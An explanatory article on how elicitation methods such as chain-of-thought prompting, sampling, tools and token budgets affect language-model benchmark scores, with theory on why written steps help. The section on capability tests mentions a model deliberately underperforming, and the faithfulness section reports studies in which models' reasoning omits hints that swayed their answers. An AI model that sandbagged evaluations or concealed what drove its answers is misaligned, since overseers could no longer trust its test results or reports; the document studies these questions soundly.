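# Chain-of-thought and other elicitation methods: what they change in AI models' answers and how they spread

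## What elicitation is and why test scores depend on it

Elicitation is whatever people do to get the best performance from a trained language model. They may ask it to reason step by step, reword the request, sample many answers, supply tools or allow more computation. Most of these methods don't change the model, but they can change its test scores substantially.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a word. It writes by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. Fine-tuning, a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples, also changes the weights, but prompts and tools do not.

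Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school arithmetic word problems. The tester can give the model only the question, perhaps with an instruction (a zero-shot prompt), or put some worked examples before the question (a few-shot prompt). Many newer benchmarks consist of longer tasks, such as repairing a piece of software. For these, the tester runs the model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt.

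### A test as a pipeline

A benchmark score comes out of several steps, and only one of them is the model. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a comparison of answers with and without written reasoning, give a compact notation for them. The tester wraps a question q in a prompt I(q), draws a response ỹ from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible texts, and runs an extractor, usually a few lines of pattern-matching code, to find the answer a in that response. A scorer then checks a against the reference answer:

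q → I(q) → ỹ ~ p(y | I(q)) → a = extract(ỹ) → score

Each arrow represents a choice somebody made, and Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed these choices one at a time on small open models. At the prompt stage, he gave the model Qwen3-8B the same five worked examples in five different orders, before the same 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This single sweep on one model shows that order can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence of how much order usually matters.

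The response stage can also fail because a token limit cuts off the model's answers. On GSM8K, the same model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens per answer, which cut off every response, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses were still cut off and the model scored 51.55%, which could easily be mistaken for the true score of a mediocre model. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens didn't improve the score, because most responses had already ended within 1,024 tokens.

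Frontier models have the same problem on hard tasks, at a larger scale. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with token budgets well above the usual ones. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions across many disciplines, rose by an average of 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Scores on HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning, rose by 0.3 points. The two larger averages are rough because the spread around each was about as big as the gain, the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and in half the runs the testers told the model whether each submission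 was right. Without this feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points.

Scores also depend on the extractor, which picks the final answer out of a model's response. Verma scored one fixed set of GSM8K responses with three plausible extraction rules and got 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. An extraction error can also produce a false finding. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one made a model look easily misled by wrong hints. The model was scored as getting 154 of 400 questions right with no hint and none of 400 right with a wrong hint, but every response marked wrong contained the correct answer, followed by a source citation that the prompt had asked for. The extractor had kept the citation as part of the answer. With the citation deleted, all 800 responses were correct.

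Parsing failures can also lower the scores of stronger models. On the linguistics problems of *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), better parsing alone raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1, while models whose output was already clean gained nothing. Because these failures affect some models more than others, they can change how models rank as well as their scores. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a science benchmark, pattern-matching failed to find an answer in 1.1% of responses from Falcon-3, a model with 7 billion weights, and in 25.2% of responses from Llama-3, which has 8 billion.

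Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters at a given position, instead of reading a written response. Verma found that this method gave one model 21.1% on MMLU, close to guessing, while reading its written answers gave 77.2%. With the prompt format used, the answer letter did not reliably belong at the position being scored. The gap was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model, so a standard correction would not fix the scores.

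### One problem, five runs

A tester might ask a model how many rolls remain after a bakery fills 23 trays with 17 rolls each and sells 286 rolls. The right answer is 105. The responses below are invented, but testers see responses of each kind.

| Run | What the model writes | Extracted answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "115" | 115 | 0 |
| Step-by-step prompt | "23 × 17 = 391. 391 − 286 = 105. The answer is 105." | 105 | 1 |
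| Five samples and a vote | Five chains of reasoning, ending in 105, 115, 105, 105 and 95 | 105 | 1 |
| Calculator | "23*17−286", which a program evaluates | 105 | 1 |
| Step-by-step prompt, answer missed | "105 rolls remain, because 23 × 17 = 391 and the bakery sold 286." | 286 | 0 |

A direct answer has no written reasoning before it. In the second run, the model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that leads to its final answer, so the 391 is already on the page when it subtracts. The vote, known as majority voting, discards mistakes that differ between samples, but it would not help if most samples made the same mistake.

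With the calculator, the model only has to set the problem up correctly. Sprague and colleagues found that models did better on mathematical and logical problems when they wrote a formal plan and an external solver carried it out than when they did both parts in prose with chain of thought.

The last run fails although the model solved the problem, because its extractor takes the final number in the response, which is 286. Even this rule, which scored highest of the three in Verma's comparison, can miss correct answers. Chains of thought generally make extraction harder because they contain many numbers that are not the answer. Sprague and colleagues adjusted their extractor for each model and dataset to limit these errors.

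### The families of methods

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which introduces a checklist for such work, names five families of technique:

- prompts that encourage strategic thinking or break a task into parts;
- access to external tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet;
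- generating several candidate responses and choosing the best;
- an agent scaffold that guides the model through repeated rounds of refinement or decision;
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's work or debate.

This list omits fine-tuning, though other lists include it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, in which elicitation includes "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage." The broader definition makes sense when evaluators want to know what a determined person could get out of a model, because anyone who has the weights can train them further.

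AISI cites research that estimates the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from multiplying training compute by five to twenty. That range is a useful rough guide, but the gain on a given task can be close to zero, as in the HealthBench result above.

### Counting repeated attempts

Once a model may try more than once, a score needs to state how many tries it had. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

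pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, a single attempt succeeds one time in ten. Ten attempts give 1 − 0.9^10, about 65%.

The formula holds for one problem at a time. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If each sample had had the same 28.8% chance of solving any problem, ten samples per problem would have solved about 97%. But p varied widely between problems. It was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three problems printed in the paper, and at 0.005 even 100 samples have only about a 39% chance of including a correct solution.

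Nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives values that are too low on average. Suppose a tester draws ten samples and one is correct. The estimate of p is 0.1 and the formula returns 65% for pass@10, although this set of ten did contain a correct answer. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n samples, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

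where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. They used 200 samples per problem and averaged the result over problems.

A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can recognise the correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the score of an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best sample. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of 100 samples from a further-trained version of Codex passed the tests. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for a single sample. A customer who wants one good reply gets something like the lower figures. The higher figure is more relevant to someone trying to break into a computer, who can often see whether an attempt worked.

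### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the highest score the same model could get with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the full gap, because the highest possible score is unknown. If a later attempt gets a higher score, the gap was at least as large as the improvement.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, built a new scaffold around the same model, which then exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

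Success on a test is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. A model that completes a task can do it, unless it got lucky, so McFadyen and colleagues require at least two successful attempts before they count a task as within a model's reach. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, the prompt may have been poor, or, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, the budget may have run out. The test result is a lower bound on ability. It is also limited in scope, because a benchmark score predicts performance on similar questions much better than on messier tasks outside the benchmark.

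If a model fails a task after a serious effort with good prompts, tools and a large budget, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability, though it is hard to say how much. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has elicited the most a model can do, so failures cannot establish an upper bound on its abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a published claim about a model's capabilities describes only a test configuration if it does not report the elicitation methods used.

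For someone choosing between two products, this is a minor problem. The buyer wants to know how the models perform in ordinary use, and can copy the vendor's set-up or try both models on real work. If the test understated one model's ability, the buyer might make a somewhat worse purchase.

A safety test usually has to support the claim that a model cannot help someone do a particular kind of harm. That claim requires an upper bound on what the model can do, which the test does not provide. Other people also keep working with the model after the testers stop. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on how well elicitation techniques work, notes that people have drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

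Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle settle the risk of misuse, provided the testers are better at elicitation than any attacker. Testers can have advantages, such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training, and can probably outdo amateurs. The assumption is much weaker against a state with its own specialists, and it fails if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. The argument also assumes that the model is trying to do well on the test. A model that deliberately underperformed would score even further below its real ability, and a system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had managed to bring out.

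*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, asks developers to publish capability results as lower bounds and to state the elicitation conditions. Although the paper is sceptical about restricting access to models, it concedes that limiting who may use a model is a rational hedge if its developer cannot say how much others will get out of it.

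## How writing out steps changes what a model computes

Written steps, like those in the bakery example, help partly because they let a model do more computation before it answers. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that does a fixed number of rounds of computation for each token. Writing down intermediate results adds tokens, so the model can go through many more rounds.

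### A fixed number of layers for each token

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, and a small network then does further arithmetic at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to predict the next token.

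All positions go through a layer at the same time, and a layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A model with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 rounds of computation that build on one another before it chooses a token. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in each round but doesn't add rounds, and neither does a harder question.

Once the model has chosen a token, that token joins the input and enters the first layer on the next pass. If the token records an intermediate result, the first layer can now use a result that was previously available only at the top layer. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe this as a greater "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution. Later positions can also read the vectors computed at earlier positions, but only at a higher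 layer than the one that produced them, so this route never returns a finished result to the first layer.

### A ball under five cups

Suppose a ball starts under the third of five cups in a row. Somebody swaps the cups at positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and finally 1 and 2. A step-by-step answer records where the ball is after each swap.

| Swap | Ball's position afterwards |
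|---|---|
| (start) | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

For each row, the model only has to read the last position it wrote and the next swap, so the hundredth row would involve the same small operation as the first.

A model that answers immediately has to work out the ball's final position from the list of swaps within its layers. If it followed the ball at one swap per layer, it would fail whenever there were more swaps than layers. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, works out what each pair does to all five positions, then combines the pairs into fours, and so on. This method handles 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. But each doubling of the list adds another round while the number of layers stays the same, so this method also fails if the list is long enough.

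In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on a harder version of the puzzle, in which every item in the list can rearrange all five positions. Models that answered at once mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, while those that learned to write the partial result after each item could do the task.

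Li and colleagues also tested whether these models could have done better only because the written chains gave them more to learn from. They trained other models to predict the same partial results without feeding them back in as input, and those models couldn't do the task well either. With the same training, shallow models could add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7, a task that splits easily into parallel parts, at least for lists of reasonable length.

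### What the theorems prove

Several theorems make this argument exact. They compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, because a circuit's depth measures how many steps must run in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially in that length. In the class NC¹, the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the number of rounds did when the model combined swaps in pairs.

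Combining rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if fixed-depth circuits could do it, they could do everything else in the class. Most theorists believe they can't, which would make TC⁰ smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. Most results about what models cannot compute when they answer directly rest on this conjecture or similar ones.

Feng and colleagues study two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, using whole numbers that wrap around at a prime. They prove, given the conjecture, that no transformer of fixed depth can answer either task directly at every input length, even if its layers grow polynomially wider with the input. A model of constant size can solve either task if it writes out its working. Their model for arithmetic has five layers and their model for equations has four, and both write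 out the solution in ordinary mathematical notation. The theorem assumes that the model's numerical precision grows only as the logarithm of the input length, which is roughly realistic.

How much writing does a model need? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, answer this for inputs of length n. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the upper bound, they show that

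TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

Here CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in time proportional to t(n). The left half means each written step can do the work of one step of the machine. The right half limits how much more the transformer could do than the machine.

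If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain is small at best, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that so few steps would help solve. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, one of a fixed set. Such a machine can track the ball in the cups puzzle, using one state for each position. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, although Merrill and Sabharwal expect running a large model that many times to be impractical.

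The proofs also assume precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. The positive results need three further idealisations: attention split equally among the positions it selects, attention that excludes the current token, and a small change to how the model normalises its vectors.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for models whose numerical precision stays fixed as the input gets longer. With T written steps, such a model can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, because it can compute one gate per token and write down the gate's value. Without written steps, these models cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones, and the proof of this limit doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. The result for models with written steps allows a different set of weights for every input length, whereas a real model has to use one set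 for all of them.

These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a model reasoning in English works anything like the constructions in the proofs. The limits on direct answers also take effect only as inputs grow, so they don't imply that a 60-layer model must fail on six swaps. Feng and colleagues also ran experiments on learning. The transformers they trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on written solutions learned the tasks and handled longer inputs. Those models had plenty of correct demonstrations to learn from, a more favourable setting than ordinary text.

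### Why a trained model gains from steps

Written steps can also help when a model has enough layers to work out the answer without them. To find the climate of France's capital, a model has to identify Paris and then recall its climate, which a few dozen layers should easily allow. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) traces the difficulty to the training data. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages link France directly to the climate of its capital. A model trained on this material learns that direct link poorly, though it learns the two separate facts well. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use those two facts to reach the answer.

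In terms of probability, suppose that A affects C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. If A and C rarely occur together in the training data, the model estimates the left side poorly, but it may have good estimates of both terms on the right. For a simple chain of variables in which the training data show only neighbours together, Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through the intermediate variables gives less biased estimates. Their idealised learner makes a uniform guess about any pair it has never seen together.

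They then tested the idea on transformers trained from scratch. Each of ten artificial worlds was a network of 100 variables that could be 0 or 1 and influenced one another, and each training sample showed only some of them. Twenty-five strongly related pairs in each world never appeared together. When the trained models predicted one member of such a pair from the other, intermediate steps improved their estimates only if the training samples had shown variables close to one another in the network. Steps the models chose themselves helped about as much as an ideal set. The experiment shows that local training data can produce a benefit from reasoning, but not how much of the benefit in commercial models comes from such data.

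*NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the website of the essayist Gwern Branwen, offers a simpler model based on errors. If a problem has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the rest, then the final answer is right with probability p^n. For five steps,

0.9^5 ≈ 59% and 0.99^5 ≈ 95%

A model that raises its reliability on each step from 90% to 99% therefore gets far more final answers right. Writing out the steps could produce such an improvement by making each one a smaller, more specific task. According to the page, small models gain little, possibly because their error rate per step is too high. Long chains remain unreliable even at 99% per step, since 100 steps all succeed only 37% of the time.

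The page describes this as a toy model. It treats errors as independent, although a model that has misread the question may get several steps wrong for the same reason. It also assumes that every step is equally hard and that the model never corrects a mistake. For the cups puzzle, it is nearly right to assume that one wrong step makes the final answer wrong, because correct swaps never bring a misplaced ball back to the right cup. But a model that checks its work could still correct the error, and then p^n would underestimate its chance of a correct answer. The formula also doesn't explain why a step should be more reliable when the model writes it down, which the accounts based on depth and training data try to explain.

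### Whether the words do the work

In all these accounts, the written steps carry information that the model needs. But a chain of thought also adds tokens, and the model can do more computation at each one, whatever the token means. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by replacing the written steps with dots.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing its chain of thought with strings of dots. The strings varied in length, up to that of the longest chain the model had written for the question. The dots didn't improve accuracy on any benchmark, and accuracy fell slightly on some.

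In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found a task on which writing dots before the answer does help. The model sees a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million weights on ten million examples, half with dots and half with written sums. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it scored 100% with dots, while a model trained to answer at once scored 66%, close to chance for this task. On lists of six, models learned the task with or without dots.

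On a second task, counting pairs in a disguised list, the best runs scored 93.6% with the question repeated as filler, 95.1% with a written chain of thought and 78.7% with neither.

To check that the model was using the dots in the first task, Pfau and colleagues froze most of it and retrained only the last attention layer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when 60% of the dots were available. But the model had been hard to train. When the training examples contained only dots, accuracy stayed at about 71%. When the steps in the training data's written chains depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning, the model failed to use the dots in eight out of nine runs.

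This failure makes sense given how a transformer works. Each dot gives the model a place to check a different pair of strings, and the model can check all the pairs at once. But no dot brings a result back to the bottom layer, so a transformer with any polynomial number of dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰. In the cups puzzle, a hundred dots would give the model a hundred places to compute in parallel but wouldn't record where the ball was after the fiftieth swap.

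Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) put five worked examples containing filler before each question. On adding two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots between the question and the answer, and Kimi K2's rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with a count from one upwards. On two-step questions about the position of a letter, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because those positions can't draw on text that comes after them. The null result of 2023 therefore doesn't hold for current models in general, although the gains so far are modest and come from short tasks chosen to have clear intermediate values.

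In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) taught models wrong steps rather than meaningless ones. They trained transformers with about 380 million weights to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a correct route and a trace, which is a step-by-step record of a standard search algorithm, A*, exploring the maze. In the "swapped" training set, the trace in every example came from another maze. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a valid route.

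| Training data | Loop-free mazes | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, no traces | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Loop-free mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The swapped traces had the right format but no connection to the maze being solved, and they worked as well as the correct ones or much better. Mixing the two kinds was worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when a minority of the traces came from other mazes and recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. Perhaps a model that has learned to rely on its trace goes wrong whenever the trace contains an error. A model trained on irrelevant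 traces may instead learn to ignore their content and use the extra positions much as Pfau's model used dots.

Even the models trained on correct traces didn't always need an error-free trace to solve a maze. When the model trained on mazes with random walls solved a maze of the same kind, its trace was error-free 81.1% of the time. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions, raised the share of these mazes it solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with error-free traces fell to 43.4%. One illegal operation makes a whole trace invalid, though, so an invalid trace could still have helped the model find the exit.

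Small models trained on one kind of puzzle are quite different from commercial systems, although fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a much larger model trained on general text, reportedly gave largely similar results. The results also don't conflict with the theorems, because a 30 × 30 maze has a fixed size and the theory doesn't imply that a transformer needs written steps to solve it.

When a model has learned from ordinary text, changing its written steps often changes its answer. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short at each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer with no chain more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. The researchers also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model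 continue from there. Ranked by how often this changed the answer, the tasks fell in nearly the same order. One problem was to find the share of a population that owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own one and 24% of those own four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written steps, the model calculated 6% and chose the closest wrong option.

Rewording the chain without changing its meaning made little difference to accuracy, so the model wasn't relying on particular words. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removes everything except numbers and symbols from chains for multiplication and dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by combining answers to smaller ones. Performance hardly changed. Replacing each written number with a single special token improved results on five-digit multiplication but worsened them on dynamic programming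 problems with larger numbers. For tasks like these, the chain works mainly as a store of intermediate results.

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, such as the ball's position in the cups puzzle. The text is what a person understands when reading the same tokens as English. The two can match, as in a correct list of the ball's positions, but the maze experiments show that a readable trace can improve performance even when its meaning is unrelated to the problem.

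### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A chain of thought is in plain language, but it may not record how the model reached its answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such text "pre-interpreted" and describes it as a possible log of a system's thoughts, though only for systems that actually use the chain in their reasoning. A chain is faithful to the extent that it reports what led to the answer, so it can be unfaithful even if every step in it is correct.

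Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), tested faithfulness by biasing models towards answers in ways unrelated to the question. In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints in the prompt, such as a remark about which answer an expert favoured. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model often didn't mention the hint in its reasoning.

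Reasoning models usually write a long thinking section followed by a separate answer. A later, broader study of 12 models with published weights, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines both parts in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the result. In 55.4% of these cases, the thinking section acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. In 11.8%, neither part acknowledged it, and in 0.5%, only the answer did. Someone who reads only the answer would therefore find no mention of the hint in about 67% of these cases, compared with about 12% for someone who reads only the thinking section.

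The rates depend on the judge that decides whether a chain acknowledges a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model rated 69.7% of cases as faithful, while a combination of keyword patterns and another model rated 82.6% as faithful. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Comparisons between studies that used different judges are therefore unreliable, and so are small differences between models.

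A more basic objection is that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues this on the grounds that the chain may still describe part of what produced the answer. One of the paper's checks takes cases that the hint test classed as unfaithful, replaces the whole chain with three dots and asks for the answer again. If the answer changes, the chain counts as faithful, because the model was using it. This is a weaker requirement than reporting every influence. A one-sided argument for option A could pass even though the pattern in the examples prompted it, since the model may need the argument to arrive at A.

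In hint tests, the model also has little need to reason, because the hint reveals the answer and the model can use it without mentioning it. A model that cannot work out the result of a long list of cup swaps in one pass has to write down the ball's position, or something equivalent, along the way. Reasoning that a model needs for a hard task should therefore be more informative than reasoning it could skip.

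Lanham and colleagues found some evidence that models rely more on their written reasoning when a task is harder for them. Without a chain of thought, their model scored 28% on AQuA, where it relied on the chain most, and 96% on the easier set of science questions, where it relied on it least. Larger models also relied less on the chain on most tasks, as did models solving easier addition problems. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, fits this pattern less well. The model relied on its chain more there than on any other task except AQuA, yet the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a model can depend on its written reasoning without gaining much from it.

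Even when a model has to write out steps to solve a problem, a person may not be able to read them. The tokens must encode the position of the ball somehow, but the theorems allow any code that the model can decode later. Which problems require written steps also depends on the model, and fewer do as models get better at using filler tokens or at answering directly.

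## Which tasks gain from step-by-step prompting

Step-by-step prompting helps most on tasks that need calculation or formal logic. On most other tasks researchers have tested, it changes accuracy by a few percentage points at most, though it lowers accuracy sharply on a few tasks. Most of the evidence comes from models released between 2022 and 2024, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length.

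### The first measurements

People had asked models for written steps before 2022, but Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the effect across five families of models. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put the same eight worked examples before each problem. Each example in the ordinary few-shot prompt contained a question and its answer, and the chain-of-thought version added a few sentences of reasoning that the researchers wrote themselves. The added reasoning raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems, with a second model checking its solutions.

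Step-by-step prompting helped more on harder problems. On a set of problems that take only one operation, the gain was tiny or negative, which is what we would expect if the steps help by storing intermediate results.

The gain also appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with ordinary examples. That threshold no longer holds. When Sprague and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B two years later, it scored 18.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 85.4% with written steps. By then, developers had begun to include a lot of step-by-step reasoning in training, which probably explains much of the difference.

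Wei and colleagues also read 100 chains that LaMDA, another Google model, wrote for GSM8K. Of the 50 that ended in the right answer, 48 contained correct reasoning. Of the 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 contained only a small mistake, such as an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the other 27 reflected a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent.

Three further prompts tested possible explanations for the gain. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, and in another it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both scored about the same as the ordinary prompt. In the third, the model wrote only an equation before the answer, which helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues conclude that GSM8K's questions are too complicated to translate straight into an equation. But the model also had to evaluate its equation without writing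 any intermediate results, so it could have failed at the calculation instead.

The same year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar effect without any examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then sent the question and the model's reasoning back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for the model to complete. On text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, this raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples with reasoning still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%. On a task much like the cups puzzle, tracking three shuffled objects, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy from 31.3% to 52.4%.

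On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with step-by-step prompting. One question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model's output stated that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it gave "house" as the answer. The expected answer was "child's room", which the model had given when it answered directly.

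One of the largest gains was an artefact of how answers were extracted. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, step-by-step prompting appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. The first score is far below chance, which suggests that the direct answers were often in the wrong form. When Kojima and colleagues ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is", direct prompting scored 54.3% and step-by-step prompting scored 52.3%. The same change hardly affected the gains on MultiArith and GSM8K.

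They also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, some of which appear below.

| Phrase added after the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| (no phrase) | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

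Every phrase that invited reasoning helped, though by very different amounts, and an irrelevant phrase didn't. This result comes from one model and one dataset. When Sprague and colleagues tried four common step-by-step prompts with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, the choice of prompt made little difference on average.

Suzgun and colleagues built BIG-Bench Hard in 2022 from tasks on which language models had looked weak without written steps. Most of its problems need algorithms, arithmetic or logic, such as working out whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. Sprague and colleagues later ran 14 models on it, and 13 did better with written steps. GPT-4o rose from 64.5% to 84.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56.9% to 83.6%. The exception was the weakest model, Llama 2 7B, which fell from 31.9% to 29.8%. A tester who used only direct answers would have badly underestimated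 most of these models.

### Results from 110 papers

The early successes led many researchers to expect written steps to help with any kind of reasoning. To check this, Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers on the same model and dataset, and extracted 1,218 comparisons covering 264 datasets. They excluded models fine-tuned to write chains of thought, as well as methods that use tools or query the model several times. If a paper had tried several prompts of either kind, they used the best one.

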